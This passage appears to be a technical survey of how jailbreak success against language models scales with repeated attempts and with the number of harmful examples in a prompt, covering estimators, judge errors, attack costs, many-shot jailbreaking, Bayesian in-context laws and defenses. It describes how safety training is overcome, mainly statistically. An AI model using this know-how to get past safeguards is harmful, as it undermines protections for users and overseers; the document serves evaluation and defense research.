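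Schaeffer and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B fits this description. It gave a harmful answer to every request within the budget, and its distribution of p had no power-law tail near zero. Hughes and colleagues report a final ASR of 94% for the model rather than 100%, probably because of their manual check, which they also blame for a plateau in the model's curve.

The exception supports the explanation, but it is a fairly weak test because the curve and the distribution of p come from the same recorded attempts. If attempts are independent, one determines the other, so they were almost certain to agree. A stronger test would estimate the distribution from a few attempts and use it to predict the outcome of many more.

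Llama 3 8B also shows that b depends on both the model and the set of requests. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once the others have been jailbroken, the curve must follow that request's own exponential. Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that this could explain the late exponential declines that other researchers have reported. Adding a few dozen much harder requests to HarmBench might have given Llama 3 8B a power law too.

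### Estimating the law from fewer attempts

The usual way to find b is to compute the ASR at several values of N and fit a straight line on logarithmic axes. Schaeffer and colleagues propose fitting the distribution of p instead and calculating the curve from it.

The most important requests are hard to estimate because they have no successes. After 1,000 attempts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 59 of the 159 requests had still not succeeded. Their observed success rate of zero is almost certainly too low an estimate of p, but the number of such requests helps to fit the distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues choose the distribution's constants to match both the requests that succeeded and the share of requests whose p is too small for the sample to detect. Averaging 1 − (1 − p)^N over the fitted distribution then gives a forecast of the ASR for any N.

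In tests on synthetic data, where the true exponent was known, the new method's relative error in b was about ten times smaller than the straight-line fit's. It reached the same accuracy with 100 to 10,000 times fewer attempts, and it still worked well when the true distribution came from a different family from the assumed one.

On real data, Schaeffer and colleagues could only check whether the two methods agreed when given all the attempts. The methods agreed closely for the math problems and less well for the jailbreaks. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the way the jailbreak attempts were sampled caused the weaker agreement. Hughes and colleagues stopped at the first success and made attempts in batches of 60, so the recorded attempts are not quite the independent draws that the method assumes.

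Kazdan and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same researchers, later ran the harder test, fitting each method to a small sample of attempts at jailbreak, math and programming tasks and comparing its forecasts with the results of up to 10,000 real attempts per item. The 2025 method consistently underestimated success at large N. It sorts the estimated values of p into bins of unequal width, which gives too much weight to very hard items.

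Their replacement fits the raw counts of successes and failures. It assumes that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose first constant, α, is also the exponent b. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) bases its own large-N law on the same assumption. Kazdan and colleagues also make each new attempt on an item with the fewest successes so far, because telling a p of 25% from a p of 75% barely helps predict what happens after 1,000 attempts. Their forecasts were the closest to the real results across the models and datasets they tried.

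Straight-line fits did worst and sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. That criticism only partly applies to Hughes and colleagues. Kazdan and colleagues write the regression as a power law in N for the ASR itself, but Hughes and colleagues use a power law for −log ASR, which can never predict an ASR above 100%. Kazdan and colleagues' other objections still apply. Estimates at different values of N reuse the same attempts, so they aren't independent data points, and a line fitted at small N may have a slope that doesn't hold at larger N.

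All of these estimators assume that p stays fixed from one attempt to the next, which holds when an attacker sends random variations. An attacker who studies each refusal and adjusts the next attempt breaks this assumption, and their success could grow faster than any curve fitted to random attempts would predict.

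## How far can the attack curve be extrapolated?

A developer may be able to make only 100 attempts at each harmful request, while an attacker with a script can make 10,000. The power law that Hughes and colleagues measured predicts what the extra attempts would achieve, but three accounts from 2026 differ on whether it holds that far. In all three, some requests are harder to break than others, but the accounts differ on how many very hard requests there are, and therefore on how fast the last ones break.

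### A fixed exponent

The simplest forecast comes from SABER, a method that Feng, Liu and colleagues propose in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. Like Kazdan and colleagues, they assume that p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, follows a beta distribution across requests. The average failure rate after N attempts is then

Γ(α+β)/Γ(β) · Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N) ≈ C·N^(−α),

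where α and β are the distribution's two constants and C depends on both. (They are unrelated to the α and β of the overoptimization formulas.) The approximation is good from about 20 attempts for most of the attacks they tested.

With α = 0.4, each tenfold rise in N leaves about 40% of the failures, since 10^(−0.4) = 0.40. If 20% of requests are still unbroken after 100 attempts, 8% should be unbroken after 1,000 and 3.2% after 10,000. Getting from 20% down to 5% would take 32 times as many attempts. With α = 0.2 it would take 1,024 times as many. (The paper remarks that a small α makes risk grow rapidly, but its own formula gives the opposite.)

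Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 requests from HarmBench, using three attacks, two target models and two automated judges. For each of the twelve combinations, they made 10,000 attempts per request and applied SABER to 100 of them to predict the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline that treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate.

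The baseline does badly because, like Hughes and colleagues' resampling, it treats requests with no successful attempts as unbreakable. SABER uses the other requests to estimate how many of the unbroken ones would break with more attempts.

This is a good result for a tenfold extrapolation, though the forecast was too low for nine of the twelve combinations, by as much as 6 points. The beta distribution passed a statistical check in only nine of the twelve. Feng and colleagues attribute the three failures partly to an unusual number of requests on which the attack succeeded almost every time or almost never.

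The fitted exponent α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44 and depended heavily on the attack, so a model's exponent means little unless the attack is named. Against GPT-4.1 mini, with the same judge, α was 0.16, 0.37 and 0.99 for the three attacks. The attack with α = 0.37 had a lower success rate than the one with α = 0.16 on a single attempt, but it was ahead by the 15th and reached 93% after 1,000, compared with 75% for the other.

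A developer with a limited budget can do better by testing more requests than by making more attempts at each one. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts, α = 0.4 and β = 4, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests.

### An exponential turn

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, add a factor to the power law. In their formula, the failure rate at large N is

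C·N^(−ν)·e^(−μN).

The exponent ν plays the same role as α. The new constant μ depends on p_min, the model's chance of giving a harmful answer in the safest case, meaning the prompt or hidden context where that chance is lowest. If p_min is above zero, μ = −log(1 − p_min), which is close to p_min when p_min is small. If the chance gets arbitrarily close to zero in some cases, μ is zero and only the power law remains.

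The exponential factor is the safest case's chance of surviving N attempts, (1 − p_min)^N = e^(−μN). Dividing every case's survival chance by this factor gives the safest case a value of 1 at every N, as if it were perfectly safe. The average of the divided values then follows a power law, as long as the number of cases thins out in the right way close to the safest one.

A small μ is undetectable in a test with few attempts. With p_min = 0.1%, the extra factor is 0.90 at 100 attempts, 0.37 at 1,000 and 0.00005 at 10,000.

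Halder and colleagues sampled answers to harmful requests from open Llama and OLMo models. The failure rate followed a power law when the requests were plain, and fell faster when the prompts included adversarial text. Under attack, Llama 3.2 3B departed clearly from the power law, while the stronger GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to it. Halder and colleagues conclude that the form of the law depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

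They support this with a simplified model from the physics of disordered magnets. In the model, possible answers form clusters, some of which count as unsafe, and an attack shifts probability toward the unsafe ones. A weak shift leaves some prompts almost perfectly safe, while a strong one gives every prompt a minimum chance of failure, which produces the exponential.

### A drifting exponent

Biroli argues that there is no fixed exponent. To follow the argument, it helps to give each request a barrier, defined as −log p. The barrier is 4.6 for a request with p = 1% and 9.2 for one with p = 0.01%. After N attempts, the unbroken requests are roughly those with barriers above log N, so the failure curve follows the upper tail of the barrier distribution.

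Under SABER's beta distribution, this tail shrinks by the same factor with each equal step in the barrier, so the exponent is fixed. In Biroli's account, the barriers follow a bell curve, whose tail thins faster the further out it goes, so the exponent keeps rising, roughly in proportion to log N divided by the variance of the barriers. The bell curve comes from a model based on the physics of glasses, in which each request has a basic barrier and each random variation of the request adds a further barrier of random height.

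Biroli fitted this model to five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and ran the long test of 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests on two of them, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. With constants fitted to at most 100 variations of each request, the forecasts of the failure rate between 100 and 10,000 attempts were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 for both models. Forecasts from SABER's beta distribution were off by factors of about 1.6 and 1.9. On the smaller model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts.

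The most direct evidence for drift comes from the 7-billion-parameter model, where the measured exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.63 at 300 and 0.89 at 3,000. With a stricter judge, the values were lower but also rose steadily, from 0.13 to 0.65. A rising exponent would make forecasts that assume a fixed one too low, and most of SABER's errors are in that direction. The evidence is still narrow because it comes from two small models, and the main experiments used a kind of random variation that requires access to a model's weights, although a shorter run with text variations showed the same structure.

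Biroli attributes the exponential turn to the finite list of requests, whose hardest member eventually determines the average. Suppose a list has 100 requests, of which 99 break easily and the last has p = 0.1%. Once the 99 are broken, the average failure rate is 0.999^N/100, which is 0.37% at 1,000 attempts and about 0.00005% at 10,000. If the list also included a request with p = 0.001%, the failure rate after 10,000 attempts would be about 0.9%. The model is the same in both cases, so the exponential fall for the shorter list depends on which requests it contains.

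To check this, Biroli recomputed the curve for random subsets of the 400 requests. Each subset followed the general law until its hardest request dominated the curve, which happened later in larger subsets.

Both accounts predict what Halder and colleagues saw, because a strong attack on a weak model raises p for every request, including the hardest, and so moves the exponential turn into the range that a test can reach. Testing a longer list of requests would help to tell the accounts apart. As the list grows, the turn should keep moving to larger N if it comes only from the length of the list, but should eventually stop moving if the safest possible request has a minimum chance of failure above zero.

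### Requests that never break

Some requests never produce a harmful answer within the attempt budget. When Biroli counted an answer as harmful only if two judges agreed, 39 of the 400 requests produced no harmful answer in all 10,000 attempts on the smaller Qwen model, and 43 produced none on the larger one. In a separate run of 1,950 attempts on 200 HarmBench requests, 135 requests produced none under the same rule.

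Zero successes in 10,000 attempts shows only that p is probably below 0.03%. The request may be unbreakable, or it may need 100,000 attempts. A single beta curve allows only the second possibility, because it puts no requests at exactly p = 0, so its predicted success rate always climbs to 100% in the end. In an appendix, Feng and colleagues add a constant π for the share of unbreakable requests:

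ASR = (1 − π)(1 − C·N^(−α)).

The success rate then levels off at 1 − π. Biroli instead assumes the surviving requests have barriers too high to measure, and uses the bell curve to estimate how high those barriers are.

These choices hardly affect the fit to a small test but make an enormous difference to the forecast. The following made-up curves all have a failure rate of about 50% at 10 attempts and 20% at 100:

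| Attempts | Fixed exponent of 0.4 | Exponential turn, p_min = 0.1% | Drifting exponent | 10% of requests unbreakable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 7.9% | 3.5% | 4.4% | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | 0.0002% | 0.5% | 10.6% |

Even at 1,000 attempts, the curves with the exponential turn and the drifting exponent differ by only one percentage point, or one or two requests in a set of 159. A forecast that extends a hundred times beyond the data depends mostly on the choice of curve.

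### When the judge shapes the curve

Judge errors can change both the form and the height of the curve. A judge that misses half of all harmful answers halves every p, which raises a power law's intercept but leaves its exponent unchanged.

False alarms distort the results more at large N. If a judge wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless answers, every request will appear to have a p of at least f, however safe the model is. This artificial p_min eventually makes the attack's measured failure rate fall exponentially with N.

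Something like this happened in Biroli's run on the smaller Qwen model. The main judge, a small safety classifier called Granite Guardian, flagged 4.4% of answers, while the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3% of the same answers. Biroli then labeled 500 answers by hand, without seeing the verdicts. Only 14% of Granite's flags were correct, compared with 79% of the HarmBench classifier's. On the 20 hardest requests, 2 of the 97 answers that Granite alone had flagged were harmful.

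Under Granite's labels, the curve turned exponential at around 100 attempts. Nearly all the apparent successes on the hardest requests were false alarms, so the turn mostly reflected Granite's error rate. Under the HarmBench classifier's labels, the curve had not turned exponential by 10,000 attempts, and the fitted model predicts that it would at about 20,000. Halder and colleagues also used an automated judge, a language model with 7 billion parameters, so false alarms could account for part of the exponential they measured.

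The ranking of attacks also depends on the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compares eight attacks on three open models. An attack that translates requests into less common languages ranked first, with a 96.0% success rate, when any answer without stock refusal phrases counted as a success, but last, at 2.7%, when a language model graded the content. In a review of the 50 selected answers for one of the models, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

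The ranking of two other attacks depended on the search procedure. One attack led the other by 32 percentage points under the original settings but trailed it by 50 when both could produce at most five answers per request. This limit also changed how the first attack searched, so the reversal can't be attributed to the budget alone.

The definition of success can determine whether the success rate rises or falls with more attempts. *The Great Pretender* (2026) measures an attack's reliability by counting a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds, instead of at least one. If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests, nine attempts give a success rate of 90% under the usual rule and 10% under the strict one, and more attempts widen the gap.

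### Calls, computing power and money

The number of attempts is a natural measure of effort when all attempts are alike. It works less well for attacks that use a second language model to plan each attempt, or that use a lot of computation before querying the target model.

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, measure effort in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. They studied four kinds of attack on several families of models and fitted a saturating exponential to each attack's success score. A standard curve of this type is

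A·(1 − e^(−F/F₀)),

where F is the number of operations, A is the ceiling and F₀ sets the scale. Success reaches 63% of the ceiling at F₀ and 95% at three times F₀, after which more computing power buys almost nothing.

This forecast is much more reassuring than a power law, under which success keeps rising slowly toward 100%. The two results may be compatible, because some of the attacks that Wang and colleagues studied improve their prompts step by step instead of making independent attempts, and such a search can run out of improvements. The two curves can also look alike over a modest range, so a fitted ceiling is weak evidence that success would stop rising at that level even with a hundred times the effort.

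He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, count calls to the target model instead. Every attack from outside a model has to make such calls, and outsiders can count them exactly but can only guess how much computation a company's private model uses. Calls are also the resource that companies control, through rate limits and account suspensions.

He and colleagues gave eleven attacks the same budget of up to 100 calls per request. Against Llama 3.1 8B, an attack that uses a second model to revise its prompts had a success rate of 60.5% after five calls, compared with 43.5% for random variation. After 100 calls, random variation was ahead by 96.0% to 91.5%. Attacks that use a fixed list of templates have no curve beyond the end of the list. The attack that needed the fewest calls to the target made many calls to its own helper model, so they report helper calls separately.

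If every attempt costs the same, measuring the attack budget in dollars instead of attempts changes the curve's intercept but not its exponent. If the failure rate after N attempts is C·N^(−α) and each attempt costs c dollars, the failure rate after spending X dollars is C·c^α·X^(−α). The exponent changes if later attempts cost more. For example, an attack that includes its whole history in every prompt has a total cost that grows roughly with N², which would halve the exponent.

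Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, put a price on a different goal, finding a universal jailbreak. They define this as one method that works on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. In July 2026 they tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on each of four leading models:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random tries | Average cost of finding one | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided tries |
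|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | about $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | about $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | lower bound only | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | lower bound only | 0 |

Expert guidance raised the success rate per try from 6.3% to 77% for Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a dollar figure from random search is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker would pay. The zero success rates don't rule out a true rate of up to about 3 in 1,000 for random combinations, and they don't cover attacks that adapt to the target's answers, which Timm and colleagues deliberately left out.

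The effort needed to find a universal jailbreak also can't be plotted on the same curve as the effort needed to break one request, because an attacker who has found one can reuse it on the next request with a single call.

### Whether safeguards change the slope

A safeguard can raise the attack curve's height or flatten its slope, and a flatter slope helps more as the attacker's budget grows. It can also make some requests impossible to jailbreak, which limits the attack's success rate however large the budget is.

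Biroli's fits include the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after the training that turned it into an assistant, which includes safety training. The average barrier rose from 0.72 to 4.40, which corresponds to a fall in the typical p from about 49% to 1.2%. The spread of the barriers also rose, from 0.32 to 1.76. In Biroli's model, a wider spread lowers the exponent at large N, so the training improved both height and slope. But the wider spread also leaves more requests with barriers far below the average, and these requests break early.

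The attacker can undo some of this. When Biroli tripled the strength of the random variations on the smaller Qwen model, the average barrier fell from 6.77 to 3.18 and the spread fell from 1.60 to 0.55. The stronger attack was therefore more likely to succeed on the first attempt, and its curve was steeper.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Depth, Not Breadth* that single-attempt figures can be misleading when comparing defenses. They made 100 attempts at each of 100 requests on the same model. One defense stopped 99.8% of attempts and another stopped 95.6%, yet the first failed at least once on 12 requests and the second on 10.

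By these figures, about 20 attempts in 10,000 got past the first defense and about 440 got past the second. The 20 were spread over 12 requests, so many other requests probably have a small chance of breaking and would break with a larger budget. The 440 were concentrated on 10 requests that broke repeatedly. The second defense may therefore be safer against an attacker who makes many attempts, even though it let through more than 20 times as many. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the first defense's weakness to having the model judge each request in the same randomly sampled answer as its response, which gives the attacker another chance at a favorable verdict with every attempt.

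Developers' reports rarely give enough detail to separate the attack curve's slope from its height. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more informative than most because it gives both the share of individual attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one did. Individual attempts rarely succeeded in any area. For biological and chemical weapons, at least one attempt succeeded in fewer than half of the scenarios. In the other areas, including cyberattacks and influence operations, a persistent automated search could still succeed in most scenarios.

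The two figures show that a low success rate per attempt can coexist with very different outcomes for a persistent attacker, but estimating the slope requires success rates at several budgets, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that evaluators choose these budgets before testing, so that they can't pick a favorable point afterward. It also recommends reporting how similar the attempts were to one another, since 100 near-copies of one prompt and 100 independent variations can produce different curves.

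## How does harmful behavior grow with the number of examples in a prompt?

Adding examples to a prompt changes how the model responds, whereas repeating an attempt gives an attacker another random draw from a model in the same state. If a prompt lists several English words with their French translations, a language model will usually translate the next English word without being told to, which is called in-context learning. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, its effect ends with the prompt, and it usually gets stronger as the number of examples, or shots (s), increases.

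The same ability can work against safety training. If a prompt contains many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, the model may continue the pattern. During 2023, the longest prompts that models accept grew from about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) to 10 million, which made room for hundreds of examples. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) measured how the effect changed as the number of examples rose.

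### The shot law

Their main target was Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. The table gives the share of harmful questions in four categories that it answered harmfully:

| Shots | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

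The success rate was still rising at the longest prompts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens. Part of the team repeated the experiment with separate code on the HarmBench requests. With 128 shots, 31% of the requests succeeded, compared with 2% for the best other attack in HarmBench's earlier tests of this model.

Success rates reveal little at eight shots, where nearly all of them are close to zero. Anil and colleagues therefore also took harmful answers written in advance and recorded the probability P that the model assigned to each. P can rise a millionfold before a harmful answer ever turns up in a sample. Averaged over many questions, it followed

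−log P = C·s^(−α) + K.

K is the level the curve approaches as the number of shots grows. C, the intercept, is the curve's height above K at one shot, and the exponent α sets how fast the curve falls.

The formula looks like the law for repeated attempts but describes a different quantity. For a long answer, P is the probability of one exact wording, so −log P was in the hundreds of nats even for prompts that often produced some harmful answer. K also can't be zero for such answers. If a question had ten equally good harmful answers, a model that had learned the pattern perfectly would still give each a probability of 10%, so K would be log 10, or about 2.3.

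Yes-or-no questions are easier to interpret, because P is the chance of the harmful answer. Anil and colleagues used questions that test for malevolent personality traits, such as psychopathy and narcissism. They tried the psychopathy questions on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. Around 128 examples were enough to make all five models give the psychopathic answer almost every time, though this alone doesn't show that any of them had that tendency without the examples. On logarithmic axes, each model's curve became a straight line once the prompt held enough examples.

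The base model behind Claude 2.0 also followed power laws on six sets of harmless questions on subjects such as logic, trivia and common sense. The researchers take this as some evidence that the attack relies on ordinary in-context learning. If so, a developer might be unable to remove the vulnerability without making the model worse at learning from legitimate examples. But similar curves are fairly weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since many unrelated processes produce power laws.

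Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples to reach a given probability. This may not hold for every task. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, a formula in which size changed only the level that the curve approached, and not the exponent, fitted two harmless question sets well but failed on the psychopathy questions.

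### What safety training changed

Anil and colleagues refitted the curve at several points during supervised training and reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training raised C, which made harmful answers less likely when the prompt contained few or no examples, but neither lowered α.

They then trained models specifically to give harmless answers to prompts containing up to ten harmful examples, and tested them with up to 30. Again C rose while α hardly changed. K didn't change significantly during training either. A higher K would limit the attack at any prompt length. On a yes-or-no question, a K of 4.6 would keep the probability of the harmful answer at or below 1%, however many examples the prompt held.

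When K is zero, the number of shots needed to bring −log P down to a target y is

s = (C/y)^(1/α).

As with repeated attempts, doubling the intercept C multiplies the number of examples needed by 2^(1/α), or by four when α = 0.5. Suppose a model gives the harmful answer to a yes-or-no question 1% of the time after one example, so that C = 4.6. With α = 0.5, it reaches 50% at about 44 examples. Doubling C cuts the one-example probability to 0.01%, which looks like a hundredfold improvement in a short test, but the model still reaches 50% at about 177 examples. Halving α instead would leave the one-example probability at 1% but move the 50% point to about 1,950 examples.

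How much a higher intercept helps therefore depends on the exponent. With α = 0.1, doubling C would multiply the required examples by 1,024, which might exceed the model's maximum prompt length. Anil and colleagues accept that raising the intercept could be enough for a product with a limited prompt length, but they doubt that it is a lasting solution, because an attacker can lower the intercept again by combining the examples with another jailbreak.

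### A law based on Bayes' rule

In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) derive a different curve. They assume a model has learned several tasks during training and uses the examples in a prompt as evidence about which one applies. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each task after each example.

Take two tasks, complying with harmful requests and refusing them. Let w₁ and w₂ be their prior probabilities, meaning their probabilities before any examples, and let p₁ and p₂ be the chance of a harmful answer under each. After s harmful examples, the chance that the next answer is harmful is

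P = (w₁·p₁^(κs+1) + w₂·p₂^(κs+1)) / (w₁·p₁^(κs) + w₂·p₂^(κs)).

The constant κ is the weight of each example and accounts for how informative the examples are. P is an average of p₁ and p₂, weighted by the current probability of each task. Each example multiplies the odds of complying by (p₁/p₂)^κ.

For illustration, let the prior for complying be one in a million, with p₁ = 90%, p₂ = 1% and κ = 0.1. Ten examples then multiply the odds by 90:

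| Shots | Probability of the complying task | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.009% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| 30 | 42% | 39% |
| 40 | 98.5% | 89% |
| 50 | 99.98% | 90% |

As with reward hacking during training, the odds grow steadily but the rate changes suddenly, here between 20 and 40 examples.

Safety training also has different effects under the two laws. If training made the complying task a hundred times less likely at the start, an attacker would need about ten more examples under the Bayesian law, whether the original number was 30 or 300. Under the power law, a higher intercept multiplies the number of examples needed.

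Arora and colleagues first compared the laws on small models trained on artificial text from five known sources. They fitted each law to the first 5% of the points on a curve and predicted the rest. The error, as a fraction of the average measured probability, was 0.049 for the Bayesian law and 0.062 for the power law. A power law with an extra constant to keep it finite at zero examples had the largest error, 0.114, probably because there were too few points to determine the constant. When they fitted the laws to all the points, the errors were all between 0.027 and 0.028.

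They then fitted the laws to seven Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, using reasoning questions, personality questions and harmful requests. The average errors were 0.163 for the Bayesian law and 0.168 for the power law, and most differences between the laws they tried were not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that in-context learning is compatible with Bayesian updating, but they say they haven't shown that models are Bayesian.

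Arora and colleagues used the fitted constants to compare the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version trained as an assistant. The assistant had a lower prior for harmful behavior, but with enough examples the probability of the harmful task approached 100% in both versions. Alignment training made the behavior less likely at the start without making it harder to learn from examples. This agrees with the earlier finding of a higher intercept and an unchanged exponent.

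Heavier training may weaken a model's underlying knowledge as well as shift its priors. In the artificial setting, fine-tuning on one of the five text sources first shifted the priors, and enough of it also made the models worse at predicting text from the other four, even after they had seen examples. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before their priors shifted. The researchers suggest that real alignment training may leave the underlying knowledge intact because it uses so little compute compared with pretraining.

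### Several curves through the same points

A third formula lies between these two. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, keep the Bayesian framework but let each new example count for less than the one before:

log( P/(1 − P) ) = b + γ·s^c,

where b reflects the prior, γ is the strength of the evidence and c is between 0 and 1. With c = 1, every example would count equally.

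They fitted this to Llama 3.1 8B on five sets of personality questions, including psychopathy and narcissism, with up to 128 examples. They also steered the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, which adds a constant to b in their formula. The predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 for steering strengths left out of the fit. This strongly supports the way the formula combines the effects of examples and steering, but it doesn't test forecasting from short prompts to long ones, because the fit already included prompts of every length.

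The formulas can give very different predictions outside the range of the data. The earlier power law with C = 4.6 and α = 0.5 reaches 50% at 44 examples and 90% at about 1,900. A curve of the third kind with c = 0.5 that starts at 1% and also reaches 50% at 44 examples gets to 90% at 96. Real fits are harder to tell apart, because K in the power law and p₁ in the Bayesian law can both be adjusted to match the level where the measured curve flattens.

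A curve can also fit very well by one error measure and badly by another. Arora and colleagues scored the laws on probabilities, where 99% and 99.99% are almost the same. Anil and colleagues plotted −log P on a logarithmic axis, where those two values are a factor of 100 apart.

Any of these laws may be good enough to fill gaps between measured points. But a forecast far beyond the data depends heavily on which law the developer picks, as it does with repeated attempts. The claim that training changed only the intercept or only the prior also depends heavily on that choice, because each formula divides the same change among different constants.

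### Defenses that flatten the curve

The finding that training leaves the exponent unchanged has not held in every study. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, including ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks followed by appropriate answers. On prompts whose examples show an assistant insulting the user, the slope of the logarithmic plot went from −0.013 to +0.001, so further examples no longer helped the attacker.

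Fine-tuning also improved the model's actual answers, as judged by two other language models. At the longest prompt length, the judges rated 3% to 4% of answers to the insult prompts as appropriate before fine-tuning and 97% to 100% after. On three sets of harmful questions, the share rose from 54–79% to 96–99%. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original on a harmless task that it could solve only by learning from examples, which suggests that a defense need not damage in-context learning.

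Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier result to the variety of prompt formats in their training data, but prompt length could also have contributed. They trained on prompts with up to 65 examples and tested with at most 48, whereas the 2024 experiments used up to ten in training and up to 30 in testing. The newer result shows that training can flatten the curve over the range it covers, but not that the curve stays flat beyond it. On one set of harmful questions, the slope was still clearly negative after fine-tuning, at −0.011. They project that the attack would start to work again there at around 256 examples, which would take about four times as much text as they say the model accepts.

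Other defenses change the prompt rather than the model. Anil and colleagues found that placing 20 examples of refusals before a 205-shot prompt lowered the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%. Placing a written warning before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, add one example of a refusal after the user's final question. On Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the success rate on HarmBench requests from 63.5% to 4.2%. Placing the same example at the start of the prompt cut it only to 58.0%, and placing it in the middle cut it to 42.5%. With 256 harmful examples and no defense, success rates were 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3. With the defense, rates from 32 to 256 examples stayed at or below 2.1% for Gemini and 2.5% for DeepSeek. The curve with the defense looks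 flat, though Chen and colleagues did not fit a slope or an intercept.

The simple Bayesian law doesn't predict the effect of position, because under it the order of the examples makes no difference. It also predicts that one refusal should cancel roughly one harmful example, not dozens. Chen and colleagues propose that a refusal has an unusually strong effect on a model that safety training has already taught to refuse. That could explain why one refusal is enough, but not why it must come last.

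### Newer models and longer prompts

The fitted slopes and intercepts above come from models released in 2024 or earlier. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates with 0 to 12 examples on newer models that accept images as well as text. In the text version of the attack, success rose from 10.8% to 46.9% on GPT-5.4 and from 19.3% to 50.5% on Gemini 3.5. These attacks also perturbed the inputs, so the rates can't be compared directly with those for plain examples.

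Zhang and colleagues explain the rise with a two-mode Bayesian model, much like the two-task law, in which harmless examples count as evidence against the harmful mode. The data support this role for harmless examples. With eight examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4's success rate was 35.7% when all eight were harmful and 12.2% when only two were, which is close to its rate with no examples.

Their model also predicts an S-shaped curve, but the evidence for that is much weaker. The rates rose with the number of examples on all seven models, but every law discussed here predicts a rise. On GPT-5.4, the first four examples added about 18 percentage points and the next eight added another 18. Either an S-shaped curve or one in which each example adds less than the last could produce that pattern.

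Adding eight harmless examples to every prompt as a defense lowered the average benchmark score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 72.1 to 70.4. Zhang and colleagues therefore add them only when a separate detector rates the risk as uncertain, and refuse the prompt outright when it rates the risk as high. This cut the success rate of the text attack on that model from 53.1% to 24.4%, and the average benchmark score was 71.5.

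Attack success may not rise steadily when prompts are very long. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested open models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Success sometimes fell as prompts grew, and it depended more on prompt length than on the number of examples.

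## Can rare behavior at deployment be forecast from small tests?

The laws for attempts and shots describe an attacker who keeps working on a chosen request. A widely used model also receives a wide variety of other queries, so even a very rare failure will eventually happen to somebody. Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while users may send billions a day. If one query in a million causes a failure, a test of 1,000 queries will find no failures 99.9% of the time. A test of that size with no failures is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000, which would mean 3 million failures in a billion queries.

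Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose a way to learn more from tests that produce no failures. They measure how close each query came to producing a failure, then extrapolate from the queries that came closest.

### The riskiest query in n

The forecasting method uses the elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to a given query shows a given behavior. A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, but a test with one answer per query would almost certainly record it as safe. The method is meant to predict the few riskiest queries, unlike the law for repeated attempts, which describes success averaged over a benchmark.

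Q(n) is the threshold that one query in n exceeds in elicitation probability, so Q(100) marks the top 1% of queries and Q(1,000) the top 0.1%. A test of 1,000 queries gives rough estimates up to Q(1,000), but a deployment with a million queries will probably include some with elicitation probabilities near Q(1,000,000).

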